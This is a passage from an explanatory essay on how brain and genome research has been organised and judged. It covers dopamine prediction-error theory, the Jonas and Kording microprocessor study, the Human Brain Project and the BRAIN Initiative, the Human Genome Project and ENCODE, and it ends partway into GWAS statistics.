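| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Next trial, no juice | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Like the neurons' firing, the error moves from the juice to the light. When the juice is missing, the error turns negative, which matches the drop in firing. The rule also explains blocking. Once the light predicts 1, adding a sound leaves an error of 1 − 1 = 0, so the sound's prediction stays at 0. The full model gets the timing of the missing juice right by dividing the wait into many short steps, with a prediction for each.

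Schultz had published recordings since 1986 while theorists developed their ideas in parallel, so the history does not fit a simple behaviour-first order. But the recordings alone are unlikely to have suggested the equation, which came from psychology and computer science. Other scientists also took time to accept the theory. Montague recalls that journals rejected the initial primate study seven times before one published it in 1996, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society.

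### What later experiments revised

The theory passed a demanding causal test in 2013. Steinberg and colleagues used light to switch on rats' dopamine neurons when an expected reward arrived, to mimic a surprise. The rats then learned about a cue when that learning would otherwise have been blocked. Other laboratories found the same basic signal in other species and with other recording methods.

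Later experiments also found things the original rule doesn't predict. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons differ according to where in the brain they send their signals, and that many don't signal reward errors. In 2013 researchers saw dopamine rise steadily as animals approached a reward they fully expected, although the rule predicts no error there. Theorists could explain the rise by changing how predicted value grows near the goal.

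Learning without reward is harder to explain in terms of reward prediction errors. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats that were learning that one neutral cue followed another. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting both the neutral cues and reward. Dopamine may therefore signal prediction errors about more than reward.

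With the learning rate α fixed at 0.5, the prediction reaches 0.875 after three trials, whether they are one minute or ten minutes apart. In a newer experiment, however, the spacing changed how many trials mice needed to learn. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a tone. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed only 8.8, so both groups learned after about the same total time. Temporal-difference models can fit this result by giving the second group an α ten times larger, but they don't explain why α should differ. Burke and colleagues propose that the brain learns backwards, using each reward to work out which cue came before it.

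Some researchers still defend the original account. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) treats brief dopamine signals as temporal-difference errors. Even if the account eventually fails, its precision let researchers design experiments that could expose its faults.

### A microprocessor as the test animal

Nobody understands a brain well enough to check whether a neuroscientist has explained it correctly. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the field's standard methods on a machine that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in almost identical form, in an early Atari games console. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections, much as connectomics teams trace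 neurons. A simulation built from that map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours".

An engineering student can explain how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers from registers, which are small stores, to a circuit that adds them. This circuit is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any of the methods would lead towards this description.

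In the lesion analysis they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, but a neuroscientist might conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors". A transistor can look specific to Donkey Kong because that is the only one of the three games that needs the part it belongs to while starting up.

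The tuning analysis copied a common way of studying vision, in which researchers plot a neuron's firing rate against some feature of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted the spikes against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors spiked much more often at certain brightnesses, with curves like those of real neurons. None of the five they show has a direct role in setting brightness. Their activity and the picture probably both varied with the stage of the game.

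To study connectivity, they first used an algorithm that sorts transistors by their wiring. In the part of the chip that contains three registers, it found groups that hold stored values, reverse a signal or control the registers' access to a shared data line. These groups are real, and they come closer to an engineer's description than any of the other results. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't reveal the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

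A second connectivity method, Granger causality, draws an arrow from region X to region Y if X's past activity improves a forecast of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. Researchers could tell which arrows were correct only because they knew the chip's design.

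Other analyses found rhythms much like brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both signals are real, but they reveal very little about what the chip is computing.

The test shows that a method can produce orderly results on a system whose workings are known and still not reveal those workings. So if a neuroscientist gets an equally neat curve from a neuron, its neatness isn't evidence that they have found the neuron's role.

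### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is not organised like a brain. Neurons are slower than transistors, have far more inputs, and far more of them work in parallel. Brains can also compensate for damage, whereas a single jammed transistor may stop a chip, so lesions might be more informative in brains. Jonas and Kording reply that the chip should in many ways be easier to analyse, since it has one type of part, no randomness and no limits on experiments. This argument is a good reason to distrust the methods until someone validates them, but it doesn't prove that they fail on brains, where recordings from single neurons worked well for studying dopamine.

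Krakauer and colleagues think the study illustrates their own argument, but they criticise it. Nobody was playing the games, so the chip's activity hardly counted as behaviour, and the analyses tested no hypothesis about what the chip had to do. They doubt that recording a complete game would have helped. An engineer copying the machine would first study the game, including how the figures move, how the score changes and how the joystick affects them, and then ask which parts of the chip do what the game requires.

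Jonas and Kording partly agree. They say they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. Lesions would also have been more informative if the chip had been running a program that only did addition, because the transistors whose loss broke the program would have been the ones addition needs. They used ordinary games because neuroscientists can rarely isolate one computation in an animal. They also applied the methods in a simple, standard way, without the follow-up experiments a good laboratory would do, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about what a determined neuroscientist could discover.

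Jonas and Kording recommend that neuroscientists try new methods on simulated chips before trusting them on brains. Interpretability researchers now run similar tests on neural networks whose workings are already known. Jonas and Kording warn against fitting methods too closely to the chip. If chips became a standard benchmark, Goodhart's law would apply, and researchers might get very good at finding adders without getting any better at explaining brains.

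## The Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative

In 2013 the European Union and the United States each started a large programme of brain research. Henry Markram, the founder of Europe's Human Brain Project, said it would simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within a decade. The US BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) aimed to build better tools for studying brains. The European project replaced its leaders within two years and never built the simulation. The American programme kept to its plan for about ten years, then lost more than half of its budget over the next two years. The programmes also differed in funding, management and the standards people used to judge them, so this comparison alone does not show that building tools is a better goal than pursuing a distant scientific aim.

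### A promise to simulate the brain

Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, had already tried the idea on a smaller scale. In 2005 his Blue Brain Project began simulating a small piece of rat cortex, the brain's outer layer, on a supercomputer. The team recorded from a sample of real neurons and sorted them by shape and electrical behaviour. It then filled a virtual block of tissue with thousands of similar neurons and connected them by rules inferred from the sample. The model had no task, unlike the fly motion detector that Lappalainen and colleagues later trained. The team hoped that getting the parts right would produce realistic activity.

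Doing the same for a human brain was a much larger task. In 2013 the worm C. elegans, which has 302 neurons, was still the only animal with a complete wiring diagram. A person has about 86 billion neurons. Without a human wiring diagram, researchers would have had to use rules to fill in nearly all the connections.

Many neuroscientists thought the goal far-fetched from the start, but it may be why the project got funded. The European Commission chose the project as one of two "Flagships", long-term programmes meant to boost European industry, and promised it €1 billion. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubts that it would have got funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

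The project eventually received €607 million. According to Scientific American, €406 million of this came from the EU, but Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) attribute all of it to the EU in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*. The money came in four phases, and laboratories competed for grants in each, so the Commission had several chances to change the project's direction.

### The revolt of 2014

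At first, the Human Brain Project's executive committee consisted of Markram and two colleagues, who could change the project's research plan. In 2014 they cut much of its research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce abilities such as memory and language. A network of 18 laboratories left the project. Markram says there was a dispute over funding for the project's various arms.

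More than 150 scientists then signed an open letter to the Commission. They complained of poor management, thought the project had partly strayed from its scientific course, and wanted the Commission to reconsider the project's purpose before the second round of funding. The EU appointed a committee of independent specialists, who recommended that the project clarify its scientific goals and return cognitive neuroscience to its core. In February 2015 the board of directors voted to replace the executive committee with a larger board. Markram concluded that some neuroscientists were "not ready to be united under a single vision".

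All this happened within about 16 months of the launch, long before anyone could have known whether the simulation would work. The revolt is therefore better evidence about how the project was governed than about whether the simulation was feasible. Many neuroscientists already doubted the goal, but the crisis came when three people removed a whole field from the project.

### From a simulation to an atlas and a platform

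Even after the board was enlarged, the top management changed several more times between 2016 and 2020. Meanwhile, the research sped up. In 2016 the project launched six computing platforms for purposes such as brain simulation and neurorobotics, which connects models of brains to robots. The platforms were largely separate. In its last three years the project combined their technologies into EBRAINS, an online platform where scientists share data and run simulations. Even then, Viktor Jirsa, a member of the project's board, said that neurorobotics had "zero link" to the more clinical work.

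The project's best-known product is the Human Brain Atlas, a set of three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain regions. Researchers made it from postmortem brains, allowing for differences between individuals, and used it to identify six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Another group came closer to the original goal with a detailed map of part of the hippocampus. This map contains about 40 billion synapses and 5 million neurons, less than a ten-thousandth of the neurons in a human brain.

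Simulation did have a possible medical use, but on a much coarser scale. Jirsa's team makes a "digital twin" of a patient's brain by combining the patient's scans with a mathematical model that represents whole regions rather than single cells. In 2019 the team began a trial to test whether the twins help epilepsy surgeons find where seizures start and make operations more successful. The trial has recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals. This is task-first research inside a project with a very different goal, and it can succeed even if nobody ever simulates a whole brain.

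### Two verdicts on the same project

Pipa and four other outside experts gave the Commission a favourable assessment of the project after it ended. They credit it with more than 3,000 publications, 12 new companies, and progress in computer chips modelled on the brain. By their count, EBRAINS had over 1,000 datasets and nearly 8,500 returning users when the project ended. The project exceeded its targets on nine of 15 performance indicators, particularly those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS.

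Some neuroscientists, including members of the project, were much less impressed. Yves Frégnac, a member, told *Nature*, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the open letter, expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough and saw none. David Hansel, who was not part of the project, thought it never had a list of reasonable questions to answer because its goal was simply to understand the brain.

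The two sides disagree more about the project's purpose than about what it produced. Pipa and colleagues describe its specific objective as a shared computing infrastructure that would help neuroscientists collect, analyse and model data. Tools and infrastructure were among the project's main aims from the start, so the panel did not invent an easier standard afterwards. But if the project is judged on its infrastructure, it hardly matters that Markram's simulation was never produced.

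A narrower problem with the indicators is that a count of institutions measures use, so an institution whose staff looked something up in the atlas may count as much as one whose staff made a discovery with it. The Commission did not treat wide use as a sufficient reason to fund the work. In March 2023 it rejected a €38 million application to keep EBRAINS running, although it reopened the call that June.

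### Tools and a catalogue of cells

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, runs its part of the BRAIN Initiative through ten of its 27 institutes and centres. A group of outside neuroscientists, co-chaired by Cornelia Bargmann, wrote the first plan, *BRAIN 2025*, in 2014. Bargmann had argued a year earlier that wiring alone would not explain how a nervous system works. *BRAIN 2025* prioritised building tools for about five years and using them to make discoveries for the next five. It did not promise a model of the brain, and its preamble stated that "no single researcher or discovery will solve the brain's mysteries".

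The initiative's largest early project was a catalogue of the cells in the brain. *BRAIN @ 10* (Ngai, 2024) describes how it grew in stages. In 2014 ten pilot projects began developing and testing methods. In 2017 a larger network set out to use them on a whole mouse brain. Its researchers measured which genes were active in each cell, then grouped cells with similar patterns into types. Within five years they had data from more than 32 million cells and had found more than 5,000 types. The network also produced draft catalogues for humans and other primates, and a third stage now concentrates on the human brain. Starting with small pilots limited how much work the NIH would have lost if the methods had failed at that stage.

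Three other large projects followed. One develops cheaper ways to map the wiring of whole mammalian brains, another makes tools for reaching chosen types of cell, and the last combines precise measurements of behaviour with recordings from the brain. The second project has already given researchers about 1,000 new tools for carrying DNA into particular cells of the brain and spinal cord, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Director's Corner*. The initiative has also paid for early trials in people, including trials of implants that let paralysed patients communicate.

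John Ngai directs the initiative, so his review is hardly neutral, but he concedes that "we still do not understand the brain's underlying computational logic". The initiative's official mission is to revolutionise understanding of the human brain and use that knowledge to develop cures, and it has not achieved that either. Despite its tool-first goal, it also has the same problem of fragmentation as the Human Brain Project. Its large data projects hold nearly 12 petabytes in nine disconnected archives, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*, and researchers have to search several archives to find related datasets.

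### How the budget fell

The initiative is funded by a base budget that Congress sets every year and a ten-year supplement from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which fixed the amounts in advance. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

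| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

In 2023 the supplement tripled, so the BRAIN Initiative's total funding rose to its highest level even though Congress cut the base by $238 million. In 2024 the supplement fell on schedule, but Congress did not restore the base. If it had, the initiative would have had $640 million that year instead of $402 million. These cuts are poor evidence about the quality of the science, since they resulted from an old funding schedule and a one-year budget deal.

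The supplement ended with the 2026 fiscal year. If Congress leaves the base at $234 million, the budget will fall by another 45 per cent. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked Congress in the spring of 2026 to restore the base to $468 million. In June a House committee rejected the president's proposal to cut the whole NIH budget by more than a tenth, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). But Congress had not agreed on a full budget by September, when it passed a stopgap lasting until 11 December, according to the Academy for Radiology & Biomedical Imaging Research's *Academy Update* (2026).

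### New leaders and new rules for grants

The initiative has also lost both of its permanent leaders. The directors of the NIH's institutes for mental health and for neurological disorders and stroke (NINDS) lead it jointly. The mental health institute has had an acting director since June 2024. In December 2025 the Trump administration denied Walter Koroshetz, the director of NINDS, a third five-year term. Practical Neurology's *Director of the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke Ousted* (2025) reports that Koroshetz had received a positive internal review and that the NIH's director had recommended reappointing him. By May 2026 the NIH had 15 open director posts.

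A month before Koroshetz's removal, the initiative published a plan for its next ten years. Groups chaired by outside neuroscientists had produced its two earlier plans. For the new one, Ngai surveyed about 100 researchers who work for the initiative in some capacity, compiled their answers and then asked outsiders for comments. The plan gives priority to linking the archives, treatments that target particular brain circuits, research on humans, and the exchange of ideas between neuroscience and AI. Moriel Zelikowsky of the University of Utah told The Transmitter that the initiative had until now supported risky questions that fitted nowhere else at the NIH, and the article reports that some such proposals now have no place there. Anthony Movshon of New York University found the plan thoughtful but vague about how to reach its goals, and said it "doesn't give you something to argue with."

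Changes in how the NIH awards grants may matter as much as the plan. NINDS now uses about 38 per cent of its money for new and renewed research grants to fund several years upfront, up from 9 per cent in 2023 and 2024, according to its *National Advisory Neurological Disorders and Stroke Council Summary of Meeting* (2026). An institute with $10 million for new four-year grants that cost $500,000 a year each can start 20 if it pays year by year, but only five if it pays for all four years at once. Paying upfront frees money in later years, because the institute owes nothing more on those grants, but fewer laboratories get started in the meantime.

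NINDS has also stopped using a payline, a cut-off score that helped applicants judge their chances. In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing the numerical scores that applicants see with three broad categories. This would make it harder for scientists to tell whether officials are following the reviewers' judgement.

On 31 August the initiative announced a grant of about $1 million a year for teams of three to six investigators studying brain circuits. Teams had 38 days to apply, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). A short deadline favours existing teams, which conflicts with the initiative's efforts to bring physicists and engineers into neuroscience.

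### Goals, governance and money

| | Human Brain Project | BRAIN Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| **Who set the goal** | Markram and partners proposed it, and the Commission chose it | The NIH, advised until 2025 by groups under outside neuroscientists |
| **What counted as delivery** | For Markram, a simulated brain; for the Commission's panel, a working infrastructure | Tools, data and catalogues that other laboratories use |
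| **Who could change course** | Three executives until 2015, then a larger board, with the Commission deciding on each phase of funding | NIH officials through grants, Congress through the budget, and the administration through appointments |

Markram's goal of simulating the whole brain made the project harder to run. It gave the executives a reason to cut research that did not contribute to the simulation, and it offered few intermediate results that outsiders could use to judge whether the work was on track. The cell catalogue was useful at every stage, because a laboratory studying one type of mouse neuron could use the entry for that type without waiting for the human catalogue.

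But the BRAIN Initiative also had much more money. Its appropriations from 2022 to 2026 alone were about $2.45 billion, more than three times what the Human Brain Project received in total, so it would be expected to produce more. It could distribute the money through an agency that already had staff and reviewers, while the European project had to coordinate 155 institutions in 19 countries. Its cell catalogue also benefited from rapid improvements in sequencing, which geneticists had developed for other purposes. People trying to simulate a human brain had no comparable supply of data on its connections.

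The history of the Human Brain Project allows a comparison with fewer of these differences, because the project moved towards tools while keeping the same funder and many of the same scientists. Its platforms and most of its usable products came after the change. This is only modest evidence for the tool-first goal, because the project got new management at the same time and a ten-year project would normally produce more in its later years.

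## Sequencing the genome and cataloguing its parts

The White House proposal to scale up connectomics took the Human Genome Project as its model. Between 1990 and 2003, that project worked out the order of nearly all the roughly three billion letters in human DNA. This was tool-first research, because the product was a reference for other scientists and nobody had to know what the letters did to finish it. A successor, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), then tried to list the parts of the genome that do something. It had plenty of data, but biologists disagreed about what it should count, and in 2012 it published a figure that biologists still argue about.

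### Whether to sequence everything

According to *Origins of the Human Genome Project* (Cook-Deegan, 1993), three people independently had the idea of sequencing the human genome in 1984 and 1985. Robert Sinsheimer, a university chancellor, was looking for a project that would attract donors. Renato Dulbecco wanted to understand cancer. Charles DeLisi, who ran the biology programme at the US Department of Energy, was reading a report on how to detect inherited mutations, a problem that had arisen in studying the children of atomic bomb survivors. DeLisi's version went ahead because he had a budget.

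Many molecular biologists were hostile to the project. At a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1986, the discussion quickly turned from science to money. Biologists feared that one huge project would use up the budget for small grants, and cited the space shuttle as a warning. They also doubted that the Department of Energy could run it.

Geneticists could already find disease genes another way, by hunting for them one at a time. They looked for a marker, a recognisable difference in the DNA, that the affected members of a family had inherited and the healthy ones had not. In 1983 James Gusella and others used this method to trace Huntington's disease to the tip of chromosome 4, but finding the gene took another decade. Each team also had to isolate the DNA around its own gene, which the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) compared to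 searching for a needle in a haystack over and over again.

Critics had asked why anyone should sequence the whole genome when at most five per cent of it codes for proteins. The committee replied that once sequencing became cheap, it would be more efficient to sequence everything than to pick out the coding parts first, and that the rest would contain important sequences nobody suspected. It conceded that biologists would not know what most genes did for decades after the sequence was complete. But it thought the sequence would be useful as a dictionary, since a scientist who discovered an interesting gene in yeast could immediately look up its human relatives. It asked for $200 million a year in new money for 15 years, so that the project would not take funding from small grants.

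The committee wanted to delay large-scale sequencing. In 1987 the main public database held just over two million letters of human DNA, or about 0.07 per cent of the genome. The committee recommended first mapping the chromosomes, running pilot projects of about a million letters each, and funding work that could make mapping or sequencing five to ten times more efficient. It advised against building one or a few large sequencing centres until the technology improved. The plan also suited researchers looking for genes, because the maps would help them long before anyone finished the sequence.

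### Targets that outsiders could check

The committee called working out a sequence "an exercise of production, not of research". That made it easy to set targets. Anyone can count the letters in a database, and a second laboratory can check the error rate by sequencing the same stretch again. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) lists what the project aimed for and what it achieved:

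| | Target | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers for tracing inheritance | 600–1,500 | 3,000 | 1994 |
| Landmarks on the physical map | 30,000 | 52,000 | 1998 |
| Finished letters per year | 500 million | over 1,400 million | 2002 |
| Cost per finished letter | under $0.25 | under $0.09 | 2002 |
| Gene-containing DNA finished | 95% | 99% | 2003 |

"Finished" meant fewer than one error in 10,000 letters, which allows up to 300,000 errors in three billion. Officials had told Congress that the project would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and end in 2005. It cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars and ended two and a half years early. According to the Human Genome Project Information Archive, the project's leaders revised their plans in 1993 and 1998, so they were not always measuring themselves against their 1990 promises.

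At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the sequencing centres also agreed to rapidly and automatically release every assembled stretch of DNA at least 2,000 letters long. Scientists elsewhere could then use the data without waiting for a publication and see how far each centre had got.

### Celera and the missing eight per cent

The sequencing methods of the time could read only a few hundred letters at once, so researchers had to break DNA into overlapping fragments and fit them back together. If one fragment ends in GATTAC and another starts with TTACCA, they probably overlap at TTAC and together make GATTACCA. But nearly half of the human genome consists of sequences that repeat in many places with only small differences, so a fragment from inside a repeat might belong in any of those places. The 1988 committee therefore expected researchers to start with large pieces of DNA and assemble each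 one separately, using the maps to put the pieces in order.

In 1998 a new company, Celera Genomics, announced that it would skip the mapping and finish within three years. Celera, led by the geneticist Craig Venter, broke up the whole genome at once and used computers to assemble the pieces. It planned to sell access to its data. The public project responded by rushing to produce a rough draft, and in June 2000 the two sides announced their drafts together at the White House. Random sequencing had worked much better than the committee expected. But Celera also used the public project's data in its assembly, so we can't tell from the race whether Celera could have succeeded alone.

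The public draft had about 150,000 gaps. By April 2003 fewer than 400 remained, but the project's target covered only the part of the genome that contains genes, so the project could exceed it with about eight per cent of the genome still missing. Most of the missing DNA was repetitive. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first gapless human sequence, using machines that read many thousands of letters at a time. The 2022 sequence added nearly 200 million letters but only about 100 likely protein-coding genes. The Y chromosome followed in 2023. The 2003 target had therefore served researchers looking for genes well, but biologists who studied centromeres, the repetitive regions that help chromosomes separate when a cell divides, had to wait another 19 years for a complete sequence.

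### Cheap sequencing and slow medicine

At nine cents a letter, finishing a second genome in the same way would have cost about $270 million. Once a reference existed, laboratories could instead line up short fragments of another person's DNA against it and look for differences. By the genome institute's later estimates, the cost of sequencing a human genome this way fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. The steepest fall began around 2008, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of fragments in parallel. The project had ended by then, so it was only partly responsible for the fall, although those machines would have been much less useful without its reference.

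Cheap sequencing became a general measurement tool. Cells copy their active genes into a related molecule, RNA, so researchers can tell which genes are active by sequencing the RNA and matching it to the reference genome. The BRAIN Initiative's catalogue of cell types relied on this method. The genome project's lists of common variants also helped make genome-wide association studies possible.

Scientists had identified fewer than 100 human disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 by April 2003. Nearly all of those discoveries came before the finished sequence, when researchers had only maps and drafts, so the Human Genome Project was useful well before it was complete.

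Treatments took longer. When President Clinton announced the draft genome in 2000, he said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected genetic diagnosis within ten years and treatments perhaps five years later. In 2010 Collins wrote in *Nature* that the project's effects on clinical medicine had so far been modest and that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care. *The New York Times* marked the tenth anniversary with the headline "A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures".

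These reviews show that the project's leader and the president had underestimated how long medical benefits would take, but ten years is too short a time in drug development to conclude that the sequence was medically useless. The counts of letters, errors and dollars had been good measures of progress in sequencing, but nobody could have used them to forecast a cure.

### What ENCODE counted as function

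ENCODE started in 2003 with a pilot on one per cent of the genome and expanded to the rest in 2007. Its laboratories looked for signs of biochemical activity. To find where a regulatory protein attaches, for example, researchers chemically fix proteins to the DNA, break up the DNA, use an antibody to pull out the pieces that carry that protein, and sequence them. Other tests detect DNA that the cell copies into RNA, DNA that it has unpacked so that proteins can reach it, and chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around.

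In *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012), the ENCODE Project Consortium announced that it could "assign biochemical functions for 80% of the genome". The figure depends heavily on which signs of activity one accepts:

| Sign of activity, in at least one type of cell | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any of them | 80.4% |
| Copied into RNA | 62% |
| Any, leaving out RNA and the broadest histone marks | 44.2% |
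| Especially accessible, or in a region where a regulatory protein binds | 19.4% |
| A protein's recognition site, or the footprint of a bound protein | 8.5% |

For comparison, the parts of genes that code for protein make up about 1.2 per cent of the genome. The consortium defined a functional element as a stretch of DNA that encodes a defined product or shows a reproducible biochemical signature. By that definition, DNA that a cell reliably copies into RNA is functional even if the copying serves no purpose.

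Dan Graur and colleagues attacked the claim in 2013, in a paper whose title mocked ENCODE's "evolution-free gospel". They held that a piece of DNA has a function only if natural selection preserves it because of what it does. A heart also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood, because that is why animals have hearts. In a later paper, *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, Graur and two co-authors argued that by ENCODE's reasoning, a pedestrian hit by a car has the function of denting the car's hood.

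Biologists can test for this kind of function by comparing species. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but those that damage something an animal needs tend to disappear because the animal leaves fewer descendants. If humans and mice differ at 40 of every 100 letters in DNA that does nothing, but at only five of 100 in another stretch, selection has probably been removing changes from that stretch. According to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, such studies suggest that selection preserves between 3 and 15 per cent of the human genome. Critics also point to the lungfish, whose genome is 60 times larger than ours. If most DNA were doing something important, it would be hard to explain why a lungfish needs so much of it.

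Mattick and Dinger (2013) defended ENCODE in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*. They objected that the comparisons are circular, since they treat old repeats as functionless and use them as the baseline for everything else. They also attributed the very large genomes of some species partly to whole-genome duplication. The objection to the baseline is reasonable, but correcting for it doesn't bring the estimate near ENCODE's 80 per cent. Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014), in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, reported that estimates using other baselines or allowing for faster evolution came to about 12–15 per cent, and that a further 4–11 per cent might be under selection only in more recent ancestors of humans. Even the upper figures total only about a quarter of the genome.

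Kellis and his co-authors, who were members of ENCODE, conceded that biochemical signatures are often a result of function rather than its cause, and cannot prove function on their own. GATA1, a protein that switches on genes in developing red blood cells, also attaches to many sites where it has no detectable effect. ENCODE had also recorded which DNA cells copy into RNA. For one large class of RNA, 70 per cent of that DNA produced less than about one molecule per cell. Some of that RNA may be important, but some noise should be expected, because a cell would need a lot of energy to prevent every pointless copy. They considered ENCODE's maps far more important than any estimate of how much of the genome is functional.

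The critics had the better case on the percentage. Readers who heard that 80 per cent of the genome was functional would naturally have thought that this DNA mattered to the body, which the experiments had not tested. ENCODE later tightened its wording. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, a report on its third phase, requires a biochemical activity to have a mechanistic role in regulating genes or the genome. However, *Genomic indicators of gene function* still described the matter as disputed in 2026.

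Ford Doolittle, another critic, suspected a financial motive. He told Gitschier in *The Philosophical Approach* that ENCODE would not have been funded if its scientists had said that 80 per cent of the genome was junk. O'Leary had said much the same about the Human Brain Project's ambitious goal. But ENCODE had been running for nine years before its scientists made the 80 per cent claim, so the motive could at most explain how they presented their results.

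### Why the list is not an explanation

The Human Genome Project could finish because a genome has a fixed number of letters, but ENCODE has no comparable end point. A stretch of DNA may be active only in one type of cell, or only in an embryo, and the number of active stretches also depends on how weak a signal researchers count. In the 2012 data, each additional type of cell still added about 9,500 accessible sites. *An expanded registry of candidate cis-regulatory elements* (2026) raised the number of stretches that may control human genes from 0.9 million to 2.37 million, most of which still need testing.

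The catalogue is better for prediction than for explanation. The consortium could use the histone marks near a gene's start to predict fairly well how much RNA the gene produces. But cells add some of those marks as a result of copying the gene into RNA. The consortium acknowledged that these were correlations, compatible with several accounts of what causes what. Jonas and Kording ran into a similar problem with their microprocessor.

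To find out what a piece of DNA does, researchers usually have to change it and see what happens. This can mislead, since deleting some stretches that evolution has preserved causes no visible harm, perhaps because other DNA does the same job. The number of possible experiments is also enormous. *An encyclopedia of human enhancer-gene regulatory interactions* (2026) lists more than 92 million links between genes and enhancers (stretches of DNA that boost a gene's activity) across 1,458 biological samples.

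Kellis and colleagues give an example from the genes for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. A protein called BCL11A attaches to a stretch of DNA between two of these genes and helps shut down the fetal form of haemoglobin in adults. This stretch is accessible to proteins in red blood cells, so it would appear in ENCODE's catalogue, but it looks like junk by the other two standards. It shows almost no sign of preservation across mammals, partly because only primates switch off the genes for the fetal form at the adult stage. It also did nothing when researchers tested whether it could boost a gene's activity, because the test was designed to detect DNA that turns genes on.

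## From a gene to a treatment

Geneticists connected BCL11A to fetal haemoglobin in 2007 through a genome-wide association study (GWAS), a statistical scan of many people's genomes for variants that correlate with a trait or disease. That finding led to a treatment for sickle cell disease, which was approved sixteen years later. Other genetic discoveries have taken longer to help patients or have not yet helped them. Doctors have also used some drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked.

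### How a genome-wide association study works

A GWAS tests one variant at a time. Suppose that at a certain place in the genome most people have a C, but some have a T. Nearly all chromosomes come in pairs, so each person has zero, one or two Ts there. To find out whether the T goes with height, researchers fit an equation to data from many people:

height = a + b × number of Ts + adjustments + error

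Here b is the average difference in height for each extra T. The adjustments cover age, sex and ancestry. Without the ancestry adjustment, if most of the tall volunteers were Dutch, any variant common in the Netherlands would seem to make people tall. To study a disease, researchers replace height with the logarithm of the odds of having it.

They then ask how easily chance could have produced the result. Suppose each T really adds 0.2 cm. In a study of 10,000 people, the standard error of b, which is the typical size of its chance error, might be 0.1 cm. An estimate of 0.2 cm would then be two standard errors from zero, which would happen about 5 per cent of the time even if the T did nothing. Scientists often accept that risk for a single test, but a GWAS runs millions of tests. With a million useless variants, a cut-off of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false hits. Geneticists therefore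 divide 0.05 by a million, which is roughly the number of independent common variants in the genomes of people of European descent:

0.05 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

The T fails this test, but it would pass in a larger study. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so with 160,000 people it would be 0.025 cm. The same 0.2 cm would then be eight standard errors from zero, far beyond the threshold.

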